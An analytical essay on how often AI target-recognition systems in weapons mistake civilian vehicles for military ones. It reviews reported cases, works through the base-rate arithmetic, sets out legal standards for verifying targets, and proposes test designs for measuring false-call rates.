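In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a more serious failure in an experimental program for recognising missiles, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well with one sensor, which viewed the scene at a slant and had only one surface-to-surface missile to find. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that with this second set of data the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

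The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its own answers, not a measured accuracy. Simpson found this high confidence more worrying than the low accuracy. He called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. A confidence threshold would have helped little, because most of the answers were wrong and, with confidence at about 90%, many of them would have passed a threshold of 0.8.

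The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the drop. Simpson didn't name the type of sensor or say whether the program mistook other objects for missiles, missed real missiles, or both. His account fits the distribution shifts that researchers have measured in thermal images, but it is a general's summary of a test, without published data.

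Military Times later overstated the result, writing that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a test. No newer figures for the program appear to be public, so it isn't clear whether the Air Force fixed the problem, for example by training it on views from above.

### Project Maven

Project Maven is much larger. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. According to the Daily Tribune's *War, accelerated* (2026), it now combines satellite images, other sensor data and intelligence from troops to detect threats and recommend strikes.

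The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, while human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified 84%. Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and its success rate fell in other surroundings. The summary doesn't break the results down by sensor or separate the objects Maven missed from those it misclassified.

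Maven has also had successes. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces Bloomberg's account of a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, a US Army base, in which a rocket destroyed a tank that an AI program had located and identified. It was the first time American soldiers had struck a target found this way. By early 2024, Maven's algorithms had also located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. But these correct finds don't show how many other objects the software wrongly marked.

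The US military has since extended the Maven Smart System well beyond deserts. The Wire China reports that all US military commands now use it, and that its use has spread to the South China Sea. New accuracy figures for those surroundings would be more informative than the ones from 2024.

Software can label an object correctly and still contribute to a disputed attack, as a strike in Syria shows. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. A second Pentagon review followed, but its results were never made public.

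Maven correctly identified the object as a vehicle, and a more accurate classifier would have done the same. The dispute is over who was in the vehicle and whether the commander should have attacked it.

Recognition played an even smaller part in a US strike that hit a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reporting that points to ageing target databases and an overlooked note identifying the building as a school. The error was in choosing the target, so correctly labelling the image as "building" would not have prevented it.

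### Repainted vehicles in Ukraine

In 2026, Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles far behind the front, often on roads that civilians also use. Pictures then appeared of Russian military vehicles painted in vivid stripes. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, quotes experts who believe the paint is meant to confuse the drones' recognition software. The drones' cameras record visible light, so the case has little direct bearing on thermal images.

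Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the stripes push vehicles "out of distribution", so they no longer resemble the training images. His laboratory repeats the remark under the title *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). That title is stronger than the evidence, because neither the laboratory nor RFE/RL cites a measured drop in accuracy or a particular drone that failed to recognise a striped truck. The experts are inferring the effect from how classifiers work. Humphreys also expects any benefit to be short-lived, because developers can retrain the software.

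If the experts are right, the error is a missed target, the opposite of calling a tractor a tank. But correcting it could lead the system to mistake more civilian vehicles for military ones. Training a network to accept trucks in any colour or pattern makes it rely more on shape, and military and civilian trucks often have the same shape. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a network trained on military buses shouldn't extend what it has learned to school buses.

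It is unclear how much of the targeting in these attacks is automated. Some experts think that the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses, can find and strike targets by itself. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. If so, the operator can correct a wrong label before the attack, as long as the picture is clear enough.

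### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation into the attack, reports that Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe the drone chose its final target without a human operator.

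They think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software was to pick out a particular object, probably a propane tank. The drones in the attack carried video cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Ukrainian experts said the computer in the drone that hit the city was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation and code showing which objects the software had learned to attack.

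As the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita points out in *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a drone without an antenna might just be following a programmed route, so the code is stronger evidence than the missing antenna. The account of the code comes from Ukrainian specialists, who belong to one side in the war. The journalists saw the wreckage of two other drones, which had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that it made the computer in their photographs. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS considers the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, if the findings hold up.

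Even if the drone was autonomous, nobody has shown that it misrecognised anything. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that it failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded there, which sounds like a steering failure. The software may have correctly recognised a propane tank behind the building or locked on to something else, and only the drone's recorded images could show which. In either case, people chose to send the drone to a petrol station.

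Recognition software that chooses its own targets is still at the testing stage in the war in Ukraine. Ukraine says Russia has been testing drones with such software in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said Ukraine was testing its own systems in Crimea, and Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests. So far, both sides have used machine vision on a large scale only to follow a target that an operator has already selected.

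At least one of the Russian drones, the MS001, may use heat images. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* repeats reports that the drone, which Ukrainian forces intercepted in the Sumy region, carried thermal imaging for use at night. The article gives no results for how well it recognised vehicles.

### Why public cases cannot give an error rate

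Calculating a false-call rate requires knowing how many non-target vehicles the system examined, and public cases never include that number. Suppose investigators prove that a system attacked three tractors. Its false-call rate would be at least 10% if it had examined 30 tractors, but 0.1% if it had examined 3,000 and labelled no others as targets. Investigators would need the system's own records to find out how many tractors it correctly ignored.

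Even the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven assisted remains classified, according to Shabibi. Publishing it would help, but it would still leave out every vehicle that the software analyzed but nobody attacked.

The number of wrong labels is uncertain as well. Ukrainian drone makers told Military Times that they leave the final decision to a human operator. If an operator notices that the software has labeled a tractor "tank" and moves on, the error is unlikely to become public. If the operator also mistakes the tractor for a tank, the army may record a destroyed tank. The count of 48 vehicles in Iraq comes from the side that fired the shells. In Yemen, fighting kept Human Rights Watch from investigating some reports of cluster munitions.

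Civilian harm can't substitute for the missing count of classifier errors, because much of it has other causes. Wind, unexploded charges and bad decisions by commanders can all harm civilians even when the software labels targets correctly. Shabibi found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but this doesn't show how often the software misclassified an image. A classifier can also make many errors that harm nobody if people catch them in time.

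Reported cases are not a random sample either, because manufacturers and commanders publicise hits, while human rights groups and the attacked side publicise deaths. The sensors also differ between cases. Only the sensor-fuzed munitions definitely relied on heat, and they used fixed profiles rather than trained networks.

The figures for Maven and the Air Force program do come from tests, but each is a single accuracy score, which doesn't show how often the program mistakes a tractor for a tank. Suppose a program examines 50 tanks and 50 tractors and gets 60 of them right. It might have recognised only 10 tanks and correctly rejected every tractor, a false-call rate of zero, or recognised all 50 tanks and labelled 40 tractors as tanks, a false-call rate of 80%.

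## What an error rate means where most vehicles are civilian

How far to trust a "tank" label depends not only on the system's false-call rate but also on how many of the vehicles it examines are tanks. On an ordinary road, very few vehicles are tanks, and even an accurate false-call rate doesn't account for that.

### The share of labels that are right

It is easy to confuse the chance that a tank gets the label "tank" with the chance that a vehicle labelled "tank" is one. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects the two. Let p be the share of tanks among the vehicles that the system examines, d the share of tanks that it labels correctly and f its false-call rate, and suppose that all the other vehicles are civilian. Tanks with the right label then make up p × d of all vehicles, and civilian vehicles with the wrong one make up (1 − p) × f. The share of "tank" labels that are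 right is:

P(tank | "tank") = p d / [p d + (1 − p) f]

Suppose a system correctly identifies 95% of tanks and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a test with 500 of each, it labels 475 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles as tanks, so 98% of its "tank" labels are right. If the same system examines 1,000 vehicles of which only 10 are tanks, it labels on average 9.5 tanks correctly, but it also labels 2% of the other 990, or 19.8 civilian vehicles, as tanks. Only 32% of its "tank" labels are then right.

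For 95% of the labels to be correct on that road, the system could mislabel only about one civilian vehicle in 2,000. That rate, 0.05%, is a fortieth of the original. The table shows how the share of correct labels changes with the mix of traffic if the system still finds 95% of tanks.

| Tanks per 1,000 vehicles | Labels right at a 2% false-call rate | Labels right at a 0.05% false-call rate |
|---|---|---|
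| 500 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 84% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 49% | 97% |
| 10 | 32% | 95% |
| 1 | 5% | 66% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

A stricter threshold would reduce false calls but miss more tanks. If the scores of tanks and civilian vehicles followed two bell curves of the same width, a threshold that lowered the false-call rate to 0.05% would also cut the share of tanks found from 95% to about 66%.

A rate of 2% is optimistic for look-alikes. In the radar test by Wang and colleagues, the best network mistook 20.5% of the look-alikes for targets at a threshold that kept 90% of the real targets. If a system mislabeled civilian vehicles that often, 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them targets, would produce 9 right labels and 203 wrong ones. The real rate should be lower, because most cars resemble a tank far less than the howitzer and truck in that test resembled its targets. Only a test on ordinary traffic could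 show how much lower.

Even if only 32% of the vehicles it labels as tanks are tanks, the system is a great help to an analyst searching drone footage, because it cuts 1,000 vehicles to about 29 and keeps nearly all the tanks. But a weapon that attacks the first vehicle it labels a tank has a 68% chance of hitting a civilian one. Article 36 notes, without giving numbers, that when a system strikes only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. The risk grows with further strikes. Even if 95% of labels were right, ten strikes would have a 40% chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle.

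### What an average false-call rate hides

A single false-call rate for civilian vehicles averages over cars, vans, tractors and buses. Suppose the 990 civilian vehicles in the example include 940 cars and vans, which the system miscalls 0.1% of the time, and 50 tractors and buses. If the overall rate is 2%, the system miscalls 38% of the tractors and buses, and they receive about 19 of the 20 false labels.

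The average error rate also changes with the traffic. If the number of tractors and buses rises to 150 at harvest time and the total number of vehicles stays the same, the system makes about 57 false calls instead of 20, and only 14% of its "tank" labels are right. Its error rate for each kind of vehicle has not changed. A buyer therefore needs a separate rate for each kind of vehicle and can combine these rates with a count of local traffic.

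### A second look at the same vehicle

Video seems to offer an easy way out, because the system can look again. Bayes' rule has a shorter form for this, in terms of the odds that a vehicle is a tank:

odds after the label = odds before the label × d / f

In the example, d / f is 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5. The odds of a tank start at 10 to 990 and rise to about 0.48 to 1 after one "tank" label, which is the same 32% chance as before. If each further look were independent of the earlier ones, a second "tank" label would multiply the odds by 47.5 again and raise the chance of a tank to 96%. A third would raise it to 99.9%. At 30 frames a second, three frames would take a tenth of a second.

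But successive frames are far from independent. A crawler tractor that passes for a tank because of its hot engine and warm tracks has the same engine and tracks in the next frame, and the classifier still has no label for tractors. Suppose that 1.9% of civilian vehicles look like tanks to the system in every frame, and that it miscalls the rest at random 0.1% of the time. The share that it miscalls in all of n frames is:

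f(n) = 0.019 + 0.981 × 0.001ⁿ

The chance that the system labels a civilian vehicle a tank is 2% for one frame and never falls below 1.9%, however many frames follow. On the road with 10 tanks, about 19 civilian vehicles are still labelled as tanks. Even if the system recognises the same 9.5 tanks every time, the share of tank labels that are right rises only from 32% to 34%.

Repeated frames remove brief errors, such as when Skyraider's software momentarily misclassified a tree as a person. Correcting a lasting error requires a second look that can fail for a different reason, such as a view from the other side or a radar image. A second drone with the same camera and software, viewing from the same direction, adds very little.

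### What users have to know

Article 36 expects a commander to know what triggers a weapon in practice, including which unintended objects fall within its target profile, even if the commander doesn't know the sensor values involved. Whoever tested the system has to provide that knowledge. Article 36 gives the example of a system that responds to engine heat. If its developers tested it only on certain armoured vehicles, they could not properly tell a commander that it attacks only armoured vehicles, because they would not have checked what else triggers it.

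Tests on tanks measure d, the share of tanks a system finds, but not f, the share of civilian vehicles it labels as tanks. Bayes' rule shows how much that omission matters. Two systems that each find 95% of tanks would get the same result in a test on armour alone. On the road with 10 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, however, one that mislabelled no civilian vehicles would be right in every "tank" label it gave, while one that mislabelled them all would be right in fewer than 1%.

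The ICRC states in its paper that activating an autonomous weapon without knowing what, if anything, besides enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike would be an indiscriminate attack, which international humanitarian law prohibits. The user also has to understand how darkness and weather affect the sensors. For a thermal classifier, that would include knowing how it performs near thermal crossover.

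The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects a user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and it names weapons that incorporate machine learning among the likely examples. It is unclear whether the ban would cover every trained classifier, because elsewhere in the paper the ICRC is most concerned about systems whose functioning changes after activation. A classifier whose training ended at the factory doesn't change in that way.

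### Lists of things to spare

Some participants in the international debate have suggested that a weapon could also recognise what it must not attack and, for instance, switch itself off when it detects an ambulance. Article 36 objects that this reverses the law's presumption that objects are civilian unless there is evidence that they are military, because a list of protected objects leaves civilians to show that they belong on it. Many kinds of vehicle can serve as ambulances, and their markings are not always visible. Fighters might also misuse the red cross emblem if they learned that it stops an attack.

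Article 36 also worries that a commander would have to predict how two imperfect profiles interact, and might use the weapon in more places because it seems safer. It therefore suggests a rule that users must not count on the system to avoid civilian harm when they judge whether an attack is lawful. It is less concerned about simple cases, such as a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire.

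These objections are weaker against adding a tractor class, which mainly helps a classifier recognize tanks. If new classes removed nine-tenths of the false calls on tractors and buses in the example, false "tank" labels would fall from about 20 to 3. That is a large gain, but 23% of the "tank" labels would still be wrong, and an excavator would be no safer than before if the classifier had no class for it.

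Sari discusses a related option, a weapon programmed to break off its attack as soon as it detects a risk to civilians. He notes that this would severely limit the weapon's military usefulness. The weapon would also depend on the same recognition software, so if the software labelled a bus a tank, the weapon would not recognise it as a civilian vehicle.

### The duty to verify a target

The principle of distinction allows attacks on objects only if they are military objectives. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian bus becomes one only through its location, purpose or use, for example while it carries soldiers to the front. A heat image will seldom show whether a bus is carrying soldiers. The ICRC warns that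 a weapon designed to strike utility trucks used by soldiers would probably also strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. It wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to take every feasible step to check that its targets are military objectives, and customary law imposes the same duty. Sari explains that the duty applies to the particular object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that what a sensor has detected is a rocket launcher "rather than a lorry". He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed.

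"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so an attacker who takes every feasible step and still hits a tractor has not broken this rule. But choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't lower the standard. The ICRC argues that if another available weapon would let a person step in before the strike and so reduce civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to use that one.

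States disagree about how much doubt an attacker may have. Sari reports that, under an ICRC commentary on the Protocol, attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, which many consider unrealistic. Under Britain's manual, an object gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, and France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief that goes beyond speculation. Sari favours a sliding standard that weighs the military advantage against the danger of a mistake.

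Of these, only Norway's standard is easy to express as a number, and a label that is right 32% of the time doesn't meet it. With a 2% false-call rate, the label alone would meet that standard only where at least 21 of every 1,000 vehicles were tanks. Attackers may also use other evidence, so a reliable report of a tank column on the road could make up for a weak label.

The ICRC and Sari disagree about when the duty must be met. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements and can do so only before they activate the weapon. The user must therefore make sure in advance that every strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it. Sari replies that nobody can finish verifying an object the weapon has not yet found. In his analysis, the machine does part of the verification after activation, though people remain responsible for it.

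How well a machine does its part depends on what it detects. Sari compares the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for hostile radar signals, with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with trained image recognition. The Harpy detects the signal that defines its target, while the trained system relies on learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. A thermal classifier has the same weakness, because vehicles other than tanks can also have a hot engine at one end.

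On the road in the example, the dispute makes little difference. A user who expects 20 strikes on civilian vehicles can't call every possible strike lawful beforehand, and a machine whose labels are mostly wrong can't verify a target afterwards. The dispute would matter more at a false-call rate of 0.05%. Each label would be 95% likely to be right, which might satisfy several national standards, but the system would still have about a 39% chance of miscalling at least one of the 990 civilian vehicles. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes, but gives no figure for how likely that has to be.

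### The American and United Nations positions

The best-known requirement in the US Defense Department's January 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons sets no error rate. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to account for advances in AI. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg report, gives the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in early September, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 directive.

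American targeting doctrine has moved towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets by itself.

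The change from approving to monitoring would matter a great deal in the example, because a person who has to approve each of the 29 labels can refuse the 20 false ones, while a person who only monitors has to notice each mistake and stop the weapon in time. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

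International rules are also unfinished. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that at the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

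The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* relays a Reuters report that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that existing humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons in the meantime.

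The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. Their draft of June 2026 requires human judgement and control over such weapons, but not constant direct control. Sari finds that the draft offers little guidance on how users should verify targets. It does not specify which parts of the task users may leave to the machine.

### The comparison with a landmine

Palmer Luckey, who founded the American weapons company Anduril, defends autonomous weapons by comparing them with a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank. He sees no moral high ground in preferring the landmine.

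The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Article 36 describes an anti-vehicle mine that explodes under any weight above 150 kilograms, which includes practically every car, bus and tank. For such mines, d and f are both 100%, so on the road in the example they would hit 99 civilian vehicles for every tank, while weapons that relied on the recogniser would hit about two.

But Luckey's comparison is about a school bus, and an average error rate for all civilian vehicles doesn't show how often a weapon would mistake a bus for a target. If the classifier has no class for buses and labels most of them as tanks, the weapon is little better than the mine at avoiding them. To support Luckey's argument, a manufacturer would have to publish the false-call rate for buses.

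Mines are also a low standard for judging other weapons. The ICRC regards them as rudimentary autonomous weapons whose use has had unacceptable humanitarian consequences. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, and a protocol to the conventional weapons treaty requires armies to fence and monitor certain minefields to keep civilians out. A weapon used on a public road can therefore be much better than an unfenced mine and still be unlawful.

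Commanders may also use the two weapons in different places. A civilian vehicle may never drive over a mine on a closed military track, but a drone searching a public road encounters hundreds of civilian vehicles. If an army trusts the software enough to send drones where it would never have laid mines, civilian losses could rise even though each drone is more selective than a mine. An army without autonomous drones would also often use drones whose pilots choose the target, rather than mines.

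### Limits on area and time

A stronger defence of imperfect recognisers is that commanders can choose where and when to use them. On a closed stretch of front where nine of every ten vehicles are tanks, 99.8% of the system's "tank" labels would be right. Even with a false-call rate of 20%, the share would be 98%. Keeping civilians out of the area can raise that share more than any likely improvement in the software. The ICRC says armies already use most autonomous weapons this way, and it wants a treaty to allow them only where civilians and civilian objects are absent.

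Searching a smaller area does not by itself make each label more likely to be right. If a commander halves the stretch of public road that the weapon searches, the weapon will meet about 5 tanks and 495 civilian vehicles. False labels fall from 20 to 10, but still only 32% of the labels are right. That percentage rises only if the commander picks a place or an hour with a smaller proportion of civilian vehicles. A small area and a short mission do make it easier to find out what traffic the weapon will meet, and Article 36 wants commanders to limit both for that reason.

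The traffic can also change after the weapon is activated. Suppose the closed stretch holds nine tanks and one civilian car when 40 buses arrive to evacuate a nearby village. If the system mistakes 38% of buses for tanks, it will mislabel about 15 of them, and the share of its tank labels that are correct will drop from 99.8% to 36%. Someone would have to see the buses coming and be able to stop the weapon. The ICRC therefore asks that a person supervise each autonomous weapon and be able to switch it off in time or, where that isn't feasible, that the weapon destroy or disable itself.

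## Tests that would reveal the confusion before deployment

A commander can choose a suitable place and time to use a recogniser only if testers have measured how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for targets. Published tests on military vehicles seldom measure this. Many use images almost identical to the training images, and few include any vehicle outside the recogniser's list of classes. A test that would show whether it mistakes tractors for tanks needs more varied vehicles, places and weather, but no new technology.

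### Near-copies in the test

Developers often divide their images at random into a training set and a test set. With video, this puts near-copies of the training images into the test set, a problem called data leakage. If frame 500 of a DSIAC clip goes into training and frame 501 into the test, a network can label frame 501 correctly just by matching it to frame 500. Leakage probably explains much of the YOLOatr detector's drop in score from 0.996 on familiar clips to 0.377 at a new distance.

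Spacing out the training frames doesn't solve the problem. Poster and colleagues describe a thermal experiment by Mahalanobis and McIntosh, who trained a detector on every hundredth DSIAC frame and tested it on others drawn at random. The vehicle turns 40 degrees in 100 frames if it completes two laps per clip, or about 17 degrees at the 10 miles an hour given in *YOLOatr*. Either way, every test image was within about 20 degrees of a training image from the same clip. The detector found 80% of the smallest and faintest targets, with only 0.01 false alarms per square degree. Poster and colleagues think such tests give high scores, even for barely perceptible vehicles, because the frames are similar.

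The same leak affects visible-light images. According to *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026), random splits of VisDrone, a popular set of drone videos of cities, let a network score well by memorising the background.

Training on the start of each video and testing on the end only slightly reduces the inflation of test scores. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three ways of splitting images for a network that separates surface colours from the light falling on them. The network scored 17.65 decibels with a random split, 17.28 with a split by time and 16.16 on new scenes. Splitting by time removed only a quarter of the gap between the random split and new scenes, because the same objects and lighting persist through a scene.

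Engineers can easily overlook the leak. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) is based on interviews with people who develop vision software for cars. One engineer recalled pooling the images from every car and splitting them at random. All the participants who implemented such systems had encountered leakage, but those who designed or verified them said they never had. The people responsible for checking a system may therefore be the least likely to look for leakage.

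### Keeping whole groups out of training

Testers can check for this confusion with a held-out split, which keeps whole vehicles, places, seasons or cameras out of training. They can hold out one of these at a time to find out what a network depends on.

| Kept out of training | What the network may have relied on if its score drops |
|---|---|
| Individual vehicles | Details of one machine, such as a leaking exhaust |
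| Places | The ground and the objects around the vehicle |
| Seasons | The warmth of the ground or the state of the vegetation |
| Cameras | The way one camera processes its images |

Vehicles may also be harder to recognize in the new place, even for a network trained there. To check, testers can train a second network on other images from that place and compare the two networks' scores. For the main result, they should change all four at once, since a system in use will probably have to recognize a new vehicle in a new place on a new date.

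Groups can overlap. If the same tractor appears in training footage from one farm and test footage from another, the test no longer involves a new tractor. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of wildlife cameras in Britain, assigns whole groups of related images to training, validation or testing, and moves any group that links two of these sets into training. This leaves fewer test images but keeps them separate from the training data.

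### How many images a clip is worth

Near-copies also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a test has n frames in clips of m frames each, and r is the average correlation between the errors on two frames from the same clip. If different clips are independent, the effective sample size is:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) r]

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each frame's result has variance σ² and the results for any two frames in a clip have correlation r, the sum of the clip's m results has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ². The second term counts rσ² once for each ordered pair of frames. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the clip's average, (σ²/m)[1 + (m − 1)r]. This is 1 + (m − 1)r times the variance for m independent frames, so the clip contains 1/[1 + (m − 1)r] times as much information as they would.

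A DSIAC clip has 1,800 frames. With a correlation of r = 0.9, it counts as 1,800 / 1,620.1, or about 1.1 independent images. *YOLOatr* reports about 367,200 frames for the whole collection, which would count as about 227 independent images. Even with r = 0.1, a clip would count as only about ten. If the correlation stays the same, a clip of any length counts as at most 1/r images, so filming another vehicle is better than filming the same one for longer.

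Testers can use their results to estimate r, the correlation between false calls on frames from the same clip. If p is the overall false-call rate and c is the chance that one frame is a false call when another frame from the same clip is one, then r = (c − p) / (1 − p). With p at 2% and c at 90%, r is about 0.9, which is plausible for a tractor that looks like a tank from most sides.

### The look-alike test set

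A test can reveal confusion with civilian vehicles only if it includes them. The table lists seven kinds that a thermal test should cover and the features of each that could mislead a classifier.

| Vehicle | Why it might pass for a target in a heat image |
|---|---|
| Farm tractor | Hot engine, and warm tracks on some models |
| Combine harvester | Large, box-like body with a powerful engine |
| Bulldozer | Warm tracks and a low, heavy body |
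| Bus | Long body, often with the engine at the back |
| Fuel lorry | Heavy chassis, also used by armies |
| Fire engine | Engine running while parked, and sometimes a long ladder |
| Ambulance | Engine often idling, with markings that heat images may not show |

The system should not have trained on any of the individual vehicles in the test. If the developer has added a tractor class, the test needs makes of tractor that were not in the training data. It also needs some types of vehicle absent from training, to show how the system handles vehicles its developers didn't think of.

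Radar researchers have run tests of this kind for years. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) describes an early one with three MSTAR targets, the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72, and two confusers that were absent from training, the D7 bulldozer and the 2S1 howitzer. The paper also reports separate tests for confusers and background clutter. Thermal tests should separate them too, because a system that ignores warm rocks may still mistake a bulldozer for a target.

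Testers should count errors per encounter with a vehicle instead of per frame. If a system labels a bus a tank in 18 of 1,800 frames, its error rate per frame is 1%, but a weapon that acts on a single frame would have attacked the bus. An encounter with a civilian vehicle should therefore count as a false alarm if the system would have reported a target at any point under the rule it uses in the field.

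The test must also include real targets, with the threshold fixed beforehand. Otherwise a developer could pass by raising the threshold until the system never reports a tank. If the system can answer "unknown", testers should report how many tanks and how many civilian vehicles get that answer.

### Varying the conditions

Each vehicle should appear at different distances, angles and times of day, in different weather, and with its engine cold, idling or hot from driving. Seven vehicle types, five distances, eight angles, three engine states, four times of day and three kinds of weather make 10,080 combinations.

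Testers can't film every combination of conditions. Ratches writes that they have to choose a sample that gives some confidence about the rest, and that government evaluators and developers usually disagree about which sample is good enough. One compromise is to test every pair of settings together at least once, such as a bus at 3 kilometres or a cold engine in rain. That takes at least 56 combinations and usually not many more. It can miss an error that occurs only when three or more settings are combined, such as a cold bulldozer in rain at dawn, so testers should add combinations they suspect will cause errors, especially around thermal crossover.

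The results should give a false-call rate for each vehicle type and for the worst conditions. But when testers compare many combinations, the worst result is partly due to chance. If the true rate is 5% everywhere and they film ten vehicles in each of 56 combinations, the worst combination will usually have a measured rate of 20% or 30%. Testers should film that combination again with other vehicles before reporting it as a weakness.

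### How many encounters a claim needs

A system that makes no false calls in a test may still make them in use. If its true false-call rate is p, the chance of no false calls in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

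After 150 encounters without a false call, testers can be 95% confident that the false-call rate is below 2%. The road with 10 tanks among 1,000 vehicles requires a rate below 0.05%, and showing that with the same confidence takes about 6,000 encounters without a false call. The table shows how many more encounters testers need if the system makes some errors.

| False calls in the test | 95% upper bound | Encounters to show a rate below 2% | Encounters to show a rate below 0.05% |
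|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 150 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 240 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 320 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 530 | 21,000 |

A small test that allows no errors often fails good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.025%, half the limit, would get through 6,000 encounters without an error only 22% of the time. If the test had 21,000 encounters and allowed five errors, the same system would pass 57% of the time.

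The encounters must also be independent. A camera beside a busy road might record 6,000 vehicles in a few days, but they would share the same background, viewing angle and season. Even if errors at the same site had a correlation of only 0.01, the 6,000 encounters would be equivalent to about 98 independent ones. With the same correlation, 100 vehicles at each of 60 sites would be equivalent to about 3,000.

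Testers need far fewer encounters to find a serious confusion than to prove that errors are rare. Suppose a system mistakes 38% of tractors for tanks. The chance that it labels ten different tractors correctly is below 1%, so an afternoon on a few farms would almost certainly reveal the problem. If it made no mistakes on the ten tractors, the testers could conclude only that it probably mistakes fewer than 26% of tractors for tanks. A buyer with little money should start with a small test like this, because a failure would be conclusive.

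### Hiding the vehicle and swapping its background

A system that passes the look-alike test may still be telling tanks from tractors by the ground they stand on. The best check is to film both vehicles in each setting, such as scrub and farmland. If the system labels 30 of 100 tractors as tanks in scrub but only 5 of the same 100 on farmland, the surroundings must account for the difference, provided the weather was the same and the engines were equally warm.

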